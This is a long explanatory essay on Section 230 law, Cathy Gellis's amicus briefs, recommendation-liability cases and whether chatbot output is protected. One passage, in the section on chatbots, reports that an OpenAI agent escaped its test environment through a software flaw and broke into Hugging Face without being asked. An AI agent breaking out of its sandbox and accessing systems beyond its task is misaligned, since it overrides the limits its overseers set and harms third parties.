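# Cathy Gellis on Section 230, intermediary liability and AI

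## Who Cathy Gellis is and the law she defends

Cathy Gellis is an American technology lawyer and a persistent advocate for Section 230, the 1996 US law under which an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. She writes about the law for the online publication Techdirt and files court briefs on Section 230, copyright and AI for the Copia Institute, Techdirt's think tank. Much of her work concerns who should be legally responsible for speech that reaches its audience through someone else's computers. The hard cases were message boards when Congress passed the law, and they now include software that recommends videos and chatbots that compose answers.

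Cathy Gellis studied mass communications and sociology at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote her honors thesis on how undergraduates adopted the internet. She then worked as a webmaster in Silicon Valley and France, according to an older conference biography, Stanford Law School's *Cathy Gellis*. Her biography at LexLab, a program at UC Law San Francisco that lists her as a research fellow, says she changed careers out of frustration that "people were making the law without asking for her opinion." She earned her law degree at Boston University, with a concentration in intellectual property. Since then she has defended anonymous speakers, represented college webcasters before the Copyright Royalty Board (the federal panel that sets certain music royalties) and written briefs against surveillance by the National Security Agency. She practices in Sausalito, California. A 2026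 biography from Stanford Law School gives her title as "Attorney/Outside Policy Counsel" and calls her a regular Techdirt contributor.

### Briefs and bylines

Gellis publishes some of her writing under her own name and some as a lawyer acting for clients. Her writing for clients consists of amicus briefs, which people outside a case file to persuade or inform the court. In *Brief Amicus Curiae of M. Chris Riley*, Gellis (2023) represented three clients in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Supreme Court case about recommended videos. Riley runs his own server on Mastodon, a social network of thousands of independently run servers. The Copia Institute is the think tank arm of Floor64, the small company behind Techdirt. Engine Advocacy is a nonprofit that lobbies for startups. All three had a direct stake in the outcome. Techdirt alone had by then collected nearly two million reader comments.

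According to a footnote in that brief, the clients and their counsel wrote all of it and nobody else paid for it. Gellis therefore helped write it, but the position is her clients', and a lawyer who signs a brief must make her clients' best argument even if she privately doubts it. The same is true of the comments she has filed for Copia with the US Copyright Office.

In practice, Gellis's own views are hard to separate from her client's. In June 2026, Copia filed a brief in *NetChoice v. Murrill*, a challenge to a Louisiana law that requires age checks and parental consent on some social media. Gellis described the brief on Techdirt in the first person plural, writing that "we made three basic points." The points were that such laws harm young people, that they harm everyone else too, and that upholding this one would invite more. The article strongly suggests that she agrees with her client.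 Still, a Copia brief is firm evidence only of what Copia asked a court to do, so her articles are a better guide to her own opinions. *Cathy Gellis's Techdirt Profile* (2026) lists 254 posts.

*Murrill*, one of her latest cases, rests on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. Nine months earlier, she was counsel of record in *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case. *Brief Amicus Curiae of Floor64, Inc. d/b/a the Copia Institute* (Gellis, 2025) supported an internet provider that music companies had sued over its customers' infringement.

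### The Prodigy ruling and the statute that followed

Section 230 began as a reaction to a lawsuit. In October 1994 an unknown user of Prodigy, an early online service with about two million subscribers, posted messages on its "Money Talk" board accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel, and its case rested on Prodigy's efforts to control what appeared on its service. Prodigy advertised itself as a family-oriented network, used software to screen posts for offensive language, and contracted with "Board Leaders" who could delete messages that broke its guidelines.

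Ain (1995), in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, held for a New York trial court that those efforts made Prodigy liable as a publisher, because it had chosen "to gain the benefits of editorial control." He contrasted it with CompuServe, a rival that had won an earlier libel case because it had little or no editorial control over what it carried and so resembled a library. Prodigy objected that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand, but this did not persuade Ain. He answered the worry that networks would now stop moderating by saying that the market might well pay a service for its extra control and the resulting legal exposure.

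Ain ruled that Prodigy was a publisher and that the Board Leader was its agent, but he left open whether the posts were libelous. That is less than the outright win for Stratton Oakmont described in popular retellings, such as one by Quartz (2026). The parties then settled, and the brokerage agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned, as the press-freedom group RCFP reported at the time. The ruling still gave services a reason not to moderate, because a service that removed some bad posts risked liability for every one it missed.

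Congress removed that incentive within a year. Section 230 became law on February 8, 1996, as part of a much larger telecommunications act. It drew little attention at the time, as the law professor Goldman (2026) recalled on its thirtieth anniversary in *Eric Goldman's Techdirt Profile*. Its formal name in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects its origin in the Prodigy problem. Most of its legal effect comes from two provisions.

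Under the key sentence, subsection (c)(1), no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be treated as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from another "information content provider." Under subsection (c)(2), which covers moderation, a service is not liable for voluntarily and in good faith restricting access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable," even if the Constitution protects that material. It is also not liable for giving others the technical means to restrict access to such material.

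How Section 230 applies depends on who is the intermediary and who is the content provider. An intermediary (the statute's "interactive computer service") is any service, system or software provider that gives multiple users access to a server. Congress defined the software providers in this group by what their tools do, such as filtering, choosing, analyzing, digesting, organizing or translating content. A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. One company can be an intermediary for one sentence on a page and the content provider for the next.

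Suppose a local news site runs an accurate article about a building contractor, and a reader falsely comments that the contractor steals from clients. The contractor can sue the reader, who is the content provider. He cannot hold the site liable as the comment's publisher, because the site is only an intermediary. A second reader who reposts the comment unchanged is a "user" and has the same protection. If the site's own reporter had put the accusation in the article, Section 230 would not protect the site. It probably would not protect the site either if an editor had rewritten a harmless comment to accuse the contractor of theft, since courts ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. If the site deletes the comment, the reader who wrote it cannot successfully sue over the deletion.

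The contractor's remedy is weaker than it sounds if nobody knows who the reader is. In the Prodigy case, the poster was never identified. The most sympathetic complaint against the statute is that some people with a real injury have no one they can practically sue. In the *Gonzalez* brief, Gellis and her clients acknowledged the pull of such cases but urged the Court to resist it. They argued that Congress wanted as much good material and as little bad material online as possible, and got both by making it legally safe for services to carry speech and to remove it. If liability returned, they argued, services would carry less, stop moderating, or close.

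### Where the protection stops

Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain claims and prosecutions over sex trafficking. State law applies only where it is consistent with the statute. The most important exception for AI and copyright, which Congress included from the start, is that Section 230 does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property."

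Section 230 doesn't protect a hosting site from a copyright claim by a photographer whose picture a user uploaded without permission. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) offers the site some protection through a system called notice and takedown. To qualify, the site must meet a set of conditions, chiefly that it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains, even if no court has found infringement.

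In the *Gonzalez* brief, Gellis and her clients argued that the DMCA shows what would happen if Section 230 were weakened. Under the DMCA, they said, services take down lawful material on a bare accusation because the risk of guessing wrong is too great. They cited an appeals court ruling that Cox, the internet provider, had lost its protection by failing to act on infringement claims that no court had tested, many of them invalid. They also cited Veoh, a video site that competed with YouTube and went bankrupt before it won its DMCA case. The brief attributes the bankruptcy to the cost of the litigation. A small rival to YouTube could have failed for other reasons too, so Veoh is better evidence that a legal victory can come too late than that the DMCA puts companies out of business. The Cox example is also dated, because the Supreme Court has since ruled on secondary copyright liability,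 meaning liability for infringement that someone else commits. Law360's *IP Notebook* has been following the effects of that ruling.

The brief's third example is Craigslist, which closed its personal ads after Congress passed the 2018 sex trafficking exception. That narrow amendment led to a real loss of lawful speech, but a limited one, since the rest of the web kept hosting comments and posts much as before.

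### What Section 230 adds to the First Amendment

The First Amendment restrains government, including courts when they order someone to pay damages for speech, but not private websites. If a news site deletes a reader's comment, the reader therefore has no First Amendment claim against the site, and the site has its own First Amendment right to decide what it carries.

Gellis thinks the First Amendment already protects most of what people blame on Section 230. In a December 2020 Techdirt article, *Section 230 Isn't A Subsidy; It's A Rule Of Civil Procedure*, she wrote that even if Congress repealed the statute, the First Amendment would probably protect services from liability for both their users' content and their moderation decisions. But services would lose a way to end lawsuits quickly. The rules of civil procedure determine who can sue whom, where they can sue, and whether a case can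 go forward, and many lawsuits end on those rules before anyone argues the merits. In her account, Section 230 works the same way. It is available to any defendant who meets its criteria and is not a government favor to large companies.

If the contractor sues the news site over the reader's comment, the site can ask the judge to dismiss the claim under Section 230 based on the complaint alone, because it shows that a reader wrote the words. A First Amendment defense can depend on disputed facts, such as whether the accusation was false and what the site knew about it. Establishing those facts takes document requests, sworn testimony and possibly a trial. A large company can pay for that, but Gellis worries about defendants who have a good defense and run out of money before a court rules on it.

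Her comparison understates what the statute does, though. The First Amendment does not protect all defamation, and under traditional libel law a bookstore that knew it was selling a libelous book could be liable for it. A news site that received a detailed complaint about the false comment and left it up might lose on the same principle. Since *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 appeals court decision, courts have generally read Section 230 to bar that claim too. The statute can therefore decide who wins the contractor's case, as well as how much it costs to win. Defenders of the broad reading answer that if sites could be liable after a complaint, every complaint would give them a reason to delete. The DMCA examples in the *Gonzalez* brief are the best support for that argument.

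Gellis also warned that any change to Section 230 would "open the floodgates" to lawsuits over speech the Constitution protects. The aftermath of the 2018 exception suggests that this warning is too strong for some amendments. It fits full repeal much better. Repeal's backers include Senator Dick Durbin, who held an event in February 2026 calling for the law to expire. Techdirt's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* (2026) attacked the event.

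Her argument relies on Section 230 ending lawsuits quickly, and the courts have made that harder. Meta and TikTok face thousands of lawsuits claiming that their products addict young people. When a trial judge refused to dismiss some of the claims, the companies appealed at once, arguing that Section 230 protects them from being sued and not just from losing. On August 10, 2026, the federal appeals court for California and other western states rejected that argument and dismissed the appeals as premature. Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, wrote for the three-judge panel that Section 230 is "a defense to liability—not immunity from suit," according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion. The companies must wait until their cases end in the trial court before they can appeal the point, as *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section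 230 Losses* (2026) explained. It was published by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs.

Mike Masnick, not Gellis, wrote the reply on Techdirt. In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, Masnick (2026) relied on the statute's wording about state law: "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed." He argued that if Congress had meant only a defense to liability, the first half of that sentence would have no purpose. Nguyen read the two halves as overlapping safeguards. She noted that the Senate had described its changes to the House text, including this sentence, as "minor modifications," an unlikely label for a new immunity from suit. Masnick cited the legal historian Jeff Kosseff, who says Nguyen has the drafting history wrong and that Congress added the sentence specifically to prevent litigation.

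Trial judges can still dismiss cases early under Section 230 after the ruling. Gellis's 2020 comparison, read literally, also still holds, because a defendant who loses an ordinary motion to dismiss usually has to wait to appeal too. That is an inference from her article, which she wrote almost six years before the decision. But defendants in those western states can no longer get a quick appeal when a trial judge gets Section 230 wrong, and the operator of a one-person Mastodon server is much less able than Meta to pay for litigation through a final judgment.

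## Whether recommending content makes a service its author

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. To hold a service responsible for a user's video, a plaintiff therefore has to show that the service did more than carry it. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a murdered student argued that recommending videos was enough.

Nohemi Gonzalez, an American studying in Paris, died in the Islamic State (ISIS) attacks of November 2015. In June 2016 her relatives sued Google, which owns YouTube, under a federal law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly helped the terrorists. They alleged that YouTube had helped ISIS recruit by recommending the group's videos to viewers. A trial judge dismissed their complaints in 2017 and 2018 because third parties had made and posted the videos. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed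 in June 2021, but its judges disagreed about whether Section 230 covers recommendations. Project DisCo (2023), a blog run by a trade association to which Google belongs, recounted this history before the Supreme Court hearing. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether Section 230 protects targeted recommendations, or only traditional editorial decisions such as whether to display or withdraw an item.

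### Choosing and creating

The family's theory changed during the case. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that joined a brief on Google's side, complained that the family had offered "two mutually incompatible theories," the first based on dissents and reluctant concurrences in the lower courts. By January 2023, when Gellis filed her amicus brief for Chris Riley, the Copia Institute and Engine, she had to answer the argument that YouTube creates new content when it chooses which video to serve.

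She and her clients began by conceding that Section 230 has never protected a service for its own expression. It protects an intermediary for what they called "helping functions," meaning carrying, displaying and moderating what other people say. The dispute was about whether a recommendation is a helping function or the service's own expression.

Their next premise was that nobody can display other people's content without editorial judgment, because a service has to decide what goes at the top of the page, what goes at the bottom and what to leave out. They took this from *Force v. Facebook*, a 2019 case in which American victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives sued Facebook for hosting and recommending Hamas material. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for Facebook.

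They argued that software only automates these judgments, and pointed out in a footnote that even an alphabetical list is the product of an algorithm. Techdirt's readers rate comments as insightful or funny and flag others as abusive, and software uses the votes to decide how each comment appears. If an editor may make those choices by hand, a service may use a program to make them in bulk, even if it does so badly.

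If choosing what to show counted as creating it, that rule "would eat the whole statute," they wrote. Section 230 would never apply, because every service that displays anything has chosen how to display it.

This argument works well against the claim that choosing content is creating it, but less well against a narrower rule under which a service would lose protection only when it pushes an item at a particular person who did not ask for it. Search results and comments in date order would stay protected under that rule, so it would not nullify the whole statute. The better reply to the narrower rule is the statute's definition of an intermediary, which includes software that chooses content and does not distinguish between choosing for everyone and choosing for one viewer.

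Gellis and her clients also responded to a fallback argument, that ISIS's use of YouTube had made Google a partner in its videos. If that were so, a service would have to know which of its users were terrorists, a judgment that is difficult even for experts and often political. Nelson Mandela, for example, was on US terrorist watch lists until 2008. They argued that checking names against a government list would also end anonymous posting and silence people for what officials suspected they might say.

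### Who gave the content its objectionable quality

The judges in *Force* held that a service becomes a content provider only if it "directly and 'materially'" contributed to what made the content unlawful. Gellis and her clients restated this material contribution test as meaning that the content provider is whoever "imbued" the content with its objectionable quality. They acknowledged that this wording does not appear in *Force*.

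The change of wording has a practical purpose, since a judge can usually tell who wrote the part that the plaintiff objects to well before deciding whether it is lawful. Plenty of content that people sue over turns out to be lawful, but a service that had to wait for that ruling would already have paid for most of a lawsuit. The restated test also protects specialized services. A forum for angry political argument will attract more trouble than a forum about gardening, but it still didn't write the contentious posts it attracts.

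Roommates.com, a site that matched people looking for shared housing, shows how a service can lose Section 230 protection. To sign up, users had to answer questions about characteristics such as sex and sexual orientation by choosing from answers the site supplied. Fair housing groups sued. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop those answers, because it wrote the questions, limited the replies and made users choose one. The site kept its protection for a text box where users could write whatever they liked, even if it was discriminatory. Under this test, YouTube is like the text box. ISIS made its videos odious, and the brief found no evidence that Google had added to that.

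In 2012, the Ninth Circuit ruled again in *Roommates.com* and decided that the questions and answers had been legal all along. Gellis and her clients cited this as a reason to apply Section 230 broadly, since the site had spent years defending lawful content. The example is awkward for them because the site lost its protection over questions it wrote itself, and their own test would not have protected it.

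### What weaker protection would cost

Much of the brief concerns the consequences of a ruling for the family. Gellis and her clients relied on figures that Engine had given regulators, which showed that a motion to dismiss can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars and that defending a single frivolous claim can cost more than a startup is worth. Giving in to a demand letter is far cheaper, so a small company that cannot afford a lawsuit will often remove a post even if it is lawful.

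Techdirt had experienced this itself when Shiva Ayyadurai, who says he invented email, sued over its coverage of that claim and over a reader's comment. The speech stayed online, but the brief lists lost money, lost sleep and a general chill on what the company published. Most of the disputed words were Techdirt's own, which Section 230 does not cover, so the case is better evidence of what a speech lawsuit does to a small publisher than of what Section 230 prevents.

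Riley is more vulnerable because he runs his Mastodon server as an individual. He could form a corporation or buy insurance, but both cost money, and insurers might refuse him if the statute no longer limited the risk. He cannot read every post, and some are in languages he does not know. To avoid legal trouble, he would have to block a lot of material or leave the decisions to someone else's software, possibly Google's.

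The effect on Riley of a loss for Google would have depended on how broadly the Court ruled. According to the brief, Mastodon came with only a few algorithmic tools, mainly for trending posts and posts from other servers. Riley might have lost very little if the Court had withdrawn protection only from personalized recommendations, but he would have been as exposed as YouTube if it had held that any choice about how to display content counts as creating it. His example shows how much damage the broad version of the family's theory could do, but not that every limit on Section 230 would do the same.

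Discovery, the stage at which the parties must exchange documents, accounts for much of the expense that Engine described, but it is also how plaintiffs get a company's internal records about its policies. EPIC has observed that the large companies work hard to avoid discovery. A family that blames a product's design may have no other way to find out how the product works.

Veoh's bankruptcy and the closure of Craigslist's personal ads are less relevant to the question in *Gonzalez*, because neither company was in trouble for recommending content. Veoh was fighting a copyright case, and Craigslist was reacting to the sex trafficking exception.

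The copyright example is also out of date. A 2018 ruling in a suit by the music company BMG took away the internet provider Cox's DMCA protection. Sony and other music companies sued Cox separately. A monitoring firm had sent Cox more than 160,000 notices linking its subscribers to suspected infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled for Cox in the Sony case on March 25, 2026. A provider is now liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended the infringement, which a plaintiff can prove only by showing that the provider induced it or tailored its service to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explained.

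The obvious objection was that nobody would need the DMCA's protection any more. The majority answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses," as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to how far the majority narrowed the law.

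Gellis filed Copia's brief supporting Cox, and the ruling in Cox's favor weakens her own earlier example. A provider that ignores a doubtful complaint may still lose the DMCA's protection, but it now has a strong defense without that protection. Providers should therefore face less pressure than in 2023 to remove lawful material because of an accusation alone, though copyright owners can still bring other kinds of claims. How services behaved under the old rule is still fair evidence of the effects of that kind of liability.

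### The recommendation as the service's own act

Robert Katzmann, then the Second Circuit's chief judge, argued the opposing view in an influential partial dissent in *Force*. He wrote that when Facebook suggests a person or group to a user, it sends its own message that the user will like this content. In his view, holding Facebook liable for that message would not treat it as the publisher of anything Hamas wrote.

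Gellis and her clients would answer that a suggestion such as "You may like this" does no harm by itself, and that any danger comes from the recommended content, which someone else made. Katzmann's side can reply that the video may also do no harm until a service shows it to the person most susceptible to it. Both replies are right about causation, so causation cannot determine who provided the information.

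The Supreme Court did not resolve the disagreement. On May 18, 2023, it decided a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, about an ISIS attack on a nightclub in Istanbul. The justices held unanimously that the companies had not knowingly helped with the attack by hosting ISIS content and letting general-purpose algorithms recommend it. The Gonzalez family's claims were much the same. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court sent their case back to the Ninth Circuit and declined to apply Section 230 to a complaint that appeared to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief." By then the litigation had lasted almost seven years, although Google had won in both lower courts.

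The next major ruling went against the services. Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge," which encourages people to choke themselves on camera. The video appeared on her "For You Page," a feed that the company's software assembles for each user. She tried the challenge and died. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, revived much of the case.

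Judge Patty Shwartz relied on a Supreme Court opinion from the previous month that described the way services compile other people's speech as editorial judgment. She reasoned that if that judgment is the company's expression, it is not information that someone else provided. By recommending videos to particular users, TikTok "is engaged in its own first-party speech," she wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *TikTok Must Face Lawsuit Over 10-Year-Old Girl's Death, Court Rules* (2024). She added that the answer might differ if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

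Shwartz had in effect accepted one of the premises in the *Gonzalez* brief but drawn the opposite conclusion. Gellis and her clients had also argued that choosing what to display is expression protected by the First Amendment, and they saw Section 230 as what makes that right practical to exercise. Shwartz concluded that the same expression took TikTok outside the statute. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) called the decision "pure poppycock." Shwartz's reading is hard to reconcile with the law's origin, since Congress wrote Section 230 to protect services that, like Prodigy, exercised editorial control.

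Even EPIC, which welcomed the outcome, found the First Amendment reasoning questionable. It preferred to say that Anderson was suing over TikTok's conduct in knowingly designing a system that force-feeds videos to its most vulnerable users. This argument is stronger because it does not depend on treating a recommendation as speech.

The Anderson case also exposes a gap in the "imbued" test. The test would probably favor TikTok, since a user made the video and put the dangerous challenge in it, though this is an inference from a brief filed 19 months before the ruling. The brief also acknowledges that context can make content wrongful. Its example is a rental listing that is unlawful only because the owner failed to register the property. The user supplies the context in that example, whereas TikTok supplied it in Anderson by showing the video to a ten-year-old. Asking who imbued the content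 with its objectionable quality works well for libel, because a false accusation is false whoever reads it, but the question is much harder to answer when the harm depends on the audience.

The decision let the case proceed but did not decide whether TikTok was responsible for Nylah's death. It binds the federal trial courts in its region unless the full Third Circuit or the Supreme Court overrules it. By October 2025, a growing number of courts elsewhere had disagreed with it, according to Cahill's law firm alert *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025).

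### The Buffalo cases

The alert concerned lawsuits over a massacre in Buffalo, New York. In May 2022 a white gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket and wounded three others. He later told a court that he had believed what he read online. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and several other companies, alleging that the companies had helped to radicalize him by designing their services to be addictive and to promote extreme content.

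A trial judge let the cases go ahead. In July 2025 the New York Appellate Division reversed her decision by three votes to two in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The majority held that sorting and recommending other people's posts is publishing, which Section 230 protects. In answer to the Third Circuit, it added that if recommendations were the companies' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them, so the plaintiffs would lose either way. Goldman, in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, called the ruling significant and praised its "powerful speech-protective lines."

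The plaintiffs appealed to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), an amicus brief from a free speech center at Columbia University, proposed a middle position in which a service would keep its protection for amplifying a post but lose it if it materially contributed to the harm in some further way. This test is close to the one in the *Gonzalez* brief but leaves more room for claims about design. The judges also had to consider whether a social media service is a "product" under product liability law, according to the court's *Case Issue Statements* (2026).

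Peltz (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, that the court upheld the dismissals by four votes to three on November 23, 2026. The court did not endorse the Appellate Division's view of recommendations. The majority ruled for Meta, Google and Reddit on causation, finding the gunman's decision to kill so extraordinary that the companies' design choices could not be its legal cause. It applied Section 230 only to Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan, because the plaintiffs had never specified which features of those services were addictive.

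The companies' position in New York is weaker than the result suggests. Four of the seven judges agreed that the plaintiffs had properly alleged addictive and wrongful design, according to Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*. They were the three dissenters and Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote for the companies. A footnote in the majority opinion also limits the ruling to facts like these, where the features allegedly harmed the gunman and he then harmed the plaintiffs, so the ruling would not block a teenager who sues over her own addiction.

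Halligan also gave Gellis's side some support. She noted that the complaints could be read to blame the services partly for "the racist and extremist content they make available," and that the plaintiffs treated that content as a necessary link in the causal chain. Gellis and her clients had made the same point about ISIS's videos. But Halligan used it to reject causation, and she doubted that New York's existing test for Section 230, which asks whether a service performed a traditional editorial function, was of much use in analyzing how modern social media works.

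The day after the ruling, the plaintiffs' lawyers in one of the Buffalo cases said they were considering their options. The Supreme Court could already take up the question it left undecided in *Gonzalez* through another case. In August 2026, Meta asked it to review a Nevada decision that let the state's attorney general sue over allegedly addictive design, MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported. Meta argued that both Section 230 and the First Amendment bar the claims.

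## Who answers for what a chatbot writes

YouTube recommends videos that other people clearly made, but a chatbot's answer has no such obvious author. A user typed the question, other people wrote the text the model learned from, and a company trained the model that generated the answer. Section 230 protects the company only if the answer counts as information that someone else provided.

Gellis does not appear to have published a view on whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes, or on the lawsuits and speech laws aimed at chatbots. The *Gonzalez* brief is the best guide to how she might approach the question, but any answer drawn from it is an inference.

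### The prompt, the training text and the model

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the *Gonzalez* hearing in February 2023 that software that writes poems or polemics does more than choose, analyze or digest content, which are some of the functions Congress listed when it defined an intermediary. Two days later Matt Perault, then at the University of North Carolina, published an article arguing that Section 230 would not cover such output because the model is at least a co-author, which makes the company behind it a content provider. He debated the point with Jess Miers, a lawyer at the Chamber of Progress, in Lawfare's *Does Section 230 Protect ChatGPT?* The group has technology companies as partners, but Miers said in Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability* that they have no vote on its positions.

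In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), Miers argued that Section 230 should cover ChatGPT because it does not contribute materially to whatever makes its output unlawful. She compared it to the blank text box for which Roommates.com kept its protection, since it produces nothing until a user types a prompt, and she described its answers as transformed versions of other people's text. Courts had already protected Google for the snippets its software extracts from web pages and for the search terms it suggests, and Miers saw no legal difference between those and a chatbot's reply. She also warned that without protection, people could bait a model into producing something unlawful and then sue over it.

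Suggested search terms are a weaker precedent than she acknowledged. The court in the case she cited reasoned that a suggestion "indicates only that other websites and users have connected" the plaintiff's name with the term. That is a usually accurate report of what other people wrote or searched for. When a chatbot states that a named man committed a crime, the sentence reads as a claim about him, possibly one that nobody had made before.

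Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* that he found Miers's argument convincing. Section 230's own authors, former Republican congressman Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, sided with Perault on chatbots, though they had supported Google's reading of the law in *Gonzalez*. To qualify for protection, Cox said, a service "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content." Their recollections do not bind a court, but the two men are hard to dismiss as hostile to the statute. Ashley Johnson, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, predicted in ITIF's *Generative AI Tools Like ChatGPT Could Test Bounds of Tech Liability Shield* (2023) that courts would take the same view of chatbots, because a company would struggle to argue that it had no hand in what its own model generated.

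Perault and Miers disagree less about what the law ought to do. Perault warned that companies facing long, costly litigation whenever a prompt produced something risky would sharply limit what they offered, and that startups would suffer most. *Sorry Sydney*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, took the opposite view. It argued that companies were rushing language models to market despite known risks, and that without broader regulation, lawsuits were one of the few checks on them. A liability shield, it argued, would leave the public to bear the consequences of the companies' mistakes.

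In a reply to a reader's comment on her Techdirt article, Miers conceded that the argument about remixed text "isn't the strongest." She put more weight on the fact that the user starts the process by typing a query, but was unsure about a system that began acting entirely on its own.

By the summer of 2026 that reservation applied to real events. Masnick recounted on Techdirt how an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. People had given the agent a goal but had not asked it to break in. In the same article Masnick discussed a Ninth Circuit ruling that helps Miers less than it first appears to. Amazon had accused Perplexity, an AI company, of breaking federal hacking law through an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. The judges called the assistant a tool and held, on the record before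 them, that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. But they expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under tort law, the law of civil injuries. The user had also asked for what the assistant did, whereas people rarely ask a chatbot for a false accusation.

### A libel to order, a summary and an invention

The "imbued" test from the *Gonzalez* brief defines the content provider as whoever gave the content its objectionable quality, which makes some chatbot cases easy. If a user tells a chatbot to write a review saying that a building contractor steals from his clients, the user is the content provider because the accusation came from the user. EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), a one-page guide from the digital rights group, similarly places harmful content generated by the user at the protected end of a spectrum and content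 to which the company materially contributed at the other.

The answer changes if the chatbot adds details of its own. If a user asks only for "a bad review" and the chatbot writes that someone stole a $4,000 deposit from a named victim, the user did not supply the accusation of theft. The company would then have to argue that asking for criticism also means asking for whatever false facts the model adds.

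Now suppose a newspaper has published a libelous article about the contractor and a chatbot accurately summarizes it for a reader. It helps the company that the reporter supplied the false charge, and that the statute's definition of an intermediary includes software that digests content. The snippet case on which Miers relied, *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, also helps. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search result ran his name together with text about an unrelated case of indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Google in 2016, even though the way the snippet cut the text created the misleading impression.

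A summary loses this advantage as it departs from its source. If the chatbot presents an allegation in the article as fact, or leaves out that the police cleared the contractor, that change may be what makes the summary defamatory. Where the chatbot got the charge also matters. A chatbot that has just retrieved the article can link to it, which identifies the other content provider. If the chatbot answers from its training alone, the company may be unable to show that anybody else ever wrote the charge.

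The test counts most clearly against the company when the model invents the accusation. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit filed by a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT's summary said that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real complaint did not mention Walters, and Riehl's question was neutral. So neither Riehl nor the people who wrote the complaint imbued the summary with its defamatory quality, which leaves only the model and the company that built it.

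OpenAI could reply that nobody there chose to accuse Walters. That would be a good answer to a charge of malice, but it would do little to help OpenAI under Section 230, because the statute's definition of a content provider does not mention intent.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company under ordinary libel law, without relying on Section 230. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its errors, and Riehl soon established that the story was false. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure must prove, and that he had suffered no damages.

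*Walters* weakens the claim that AI companies cannot survive without Section 230, but Riehl was an unusually careful reader. An employer who believed a false criminal record and withdrew a job offer would be a much stronger witness for a plaintiff. The case also lasted almost two years and went through discovery, the kind of expense Gellis described in her 2020 article on civil procedure. An independent developer could not afford that as OpenAI did.

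A German court was less forgiving of a similar error. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The software had confused them with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction and treated the overviews as Google's own content, Glyn Moody reported on Techdirt in July 2026. German law has no Section 230, so the ruling is no precedent for an American judge. But the court relied on the accusation's absence from the sources, which is much the same fact an American judge would need under the "imbued" test.

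### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have removed Section 230's protection against any civil claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. It defined generative AI as a system that can produce new text, images or other media from prompts or other data.

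The magazine Reason (2023) took the bill as evidence that its sponsors privately agreed with Miers, since they would not need to remove a protection that did not exist. That inference is weak because Congress often legislates to remove doubt, and in 2023 there was considerable doubt about whether the protection existed.

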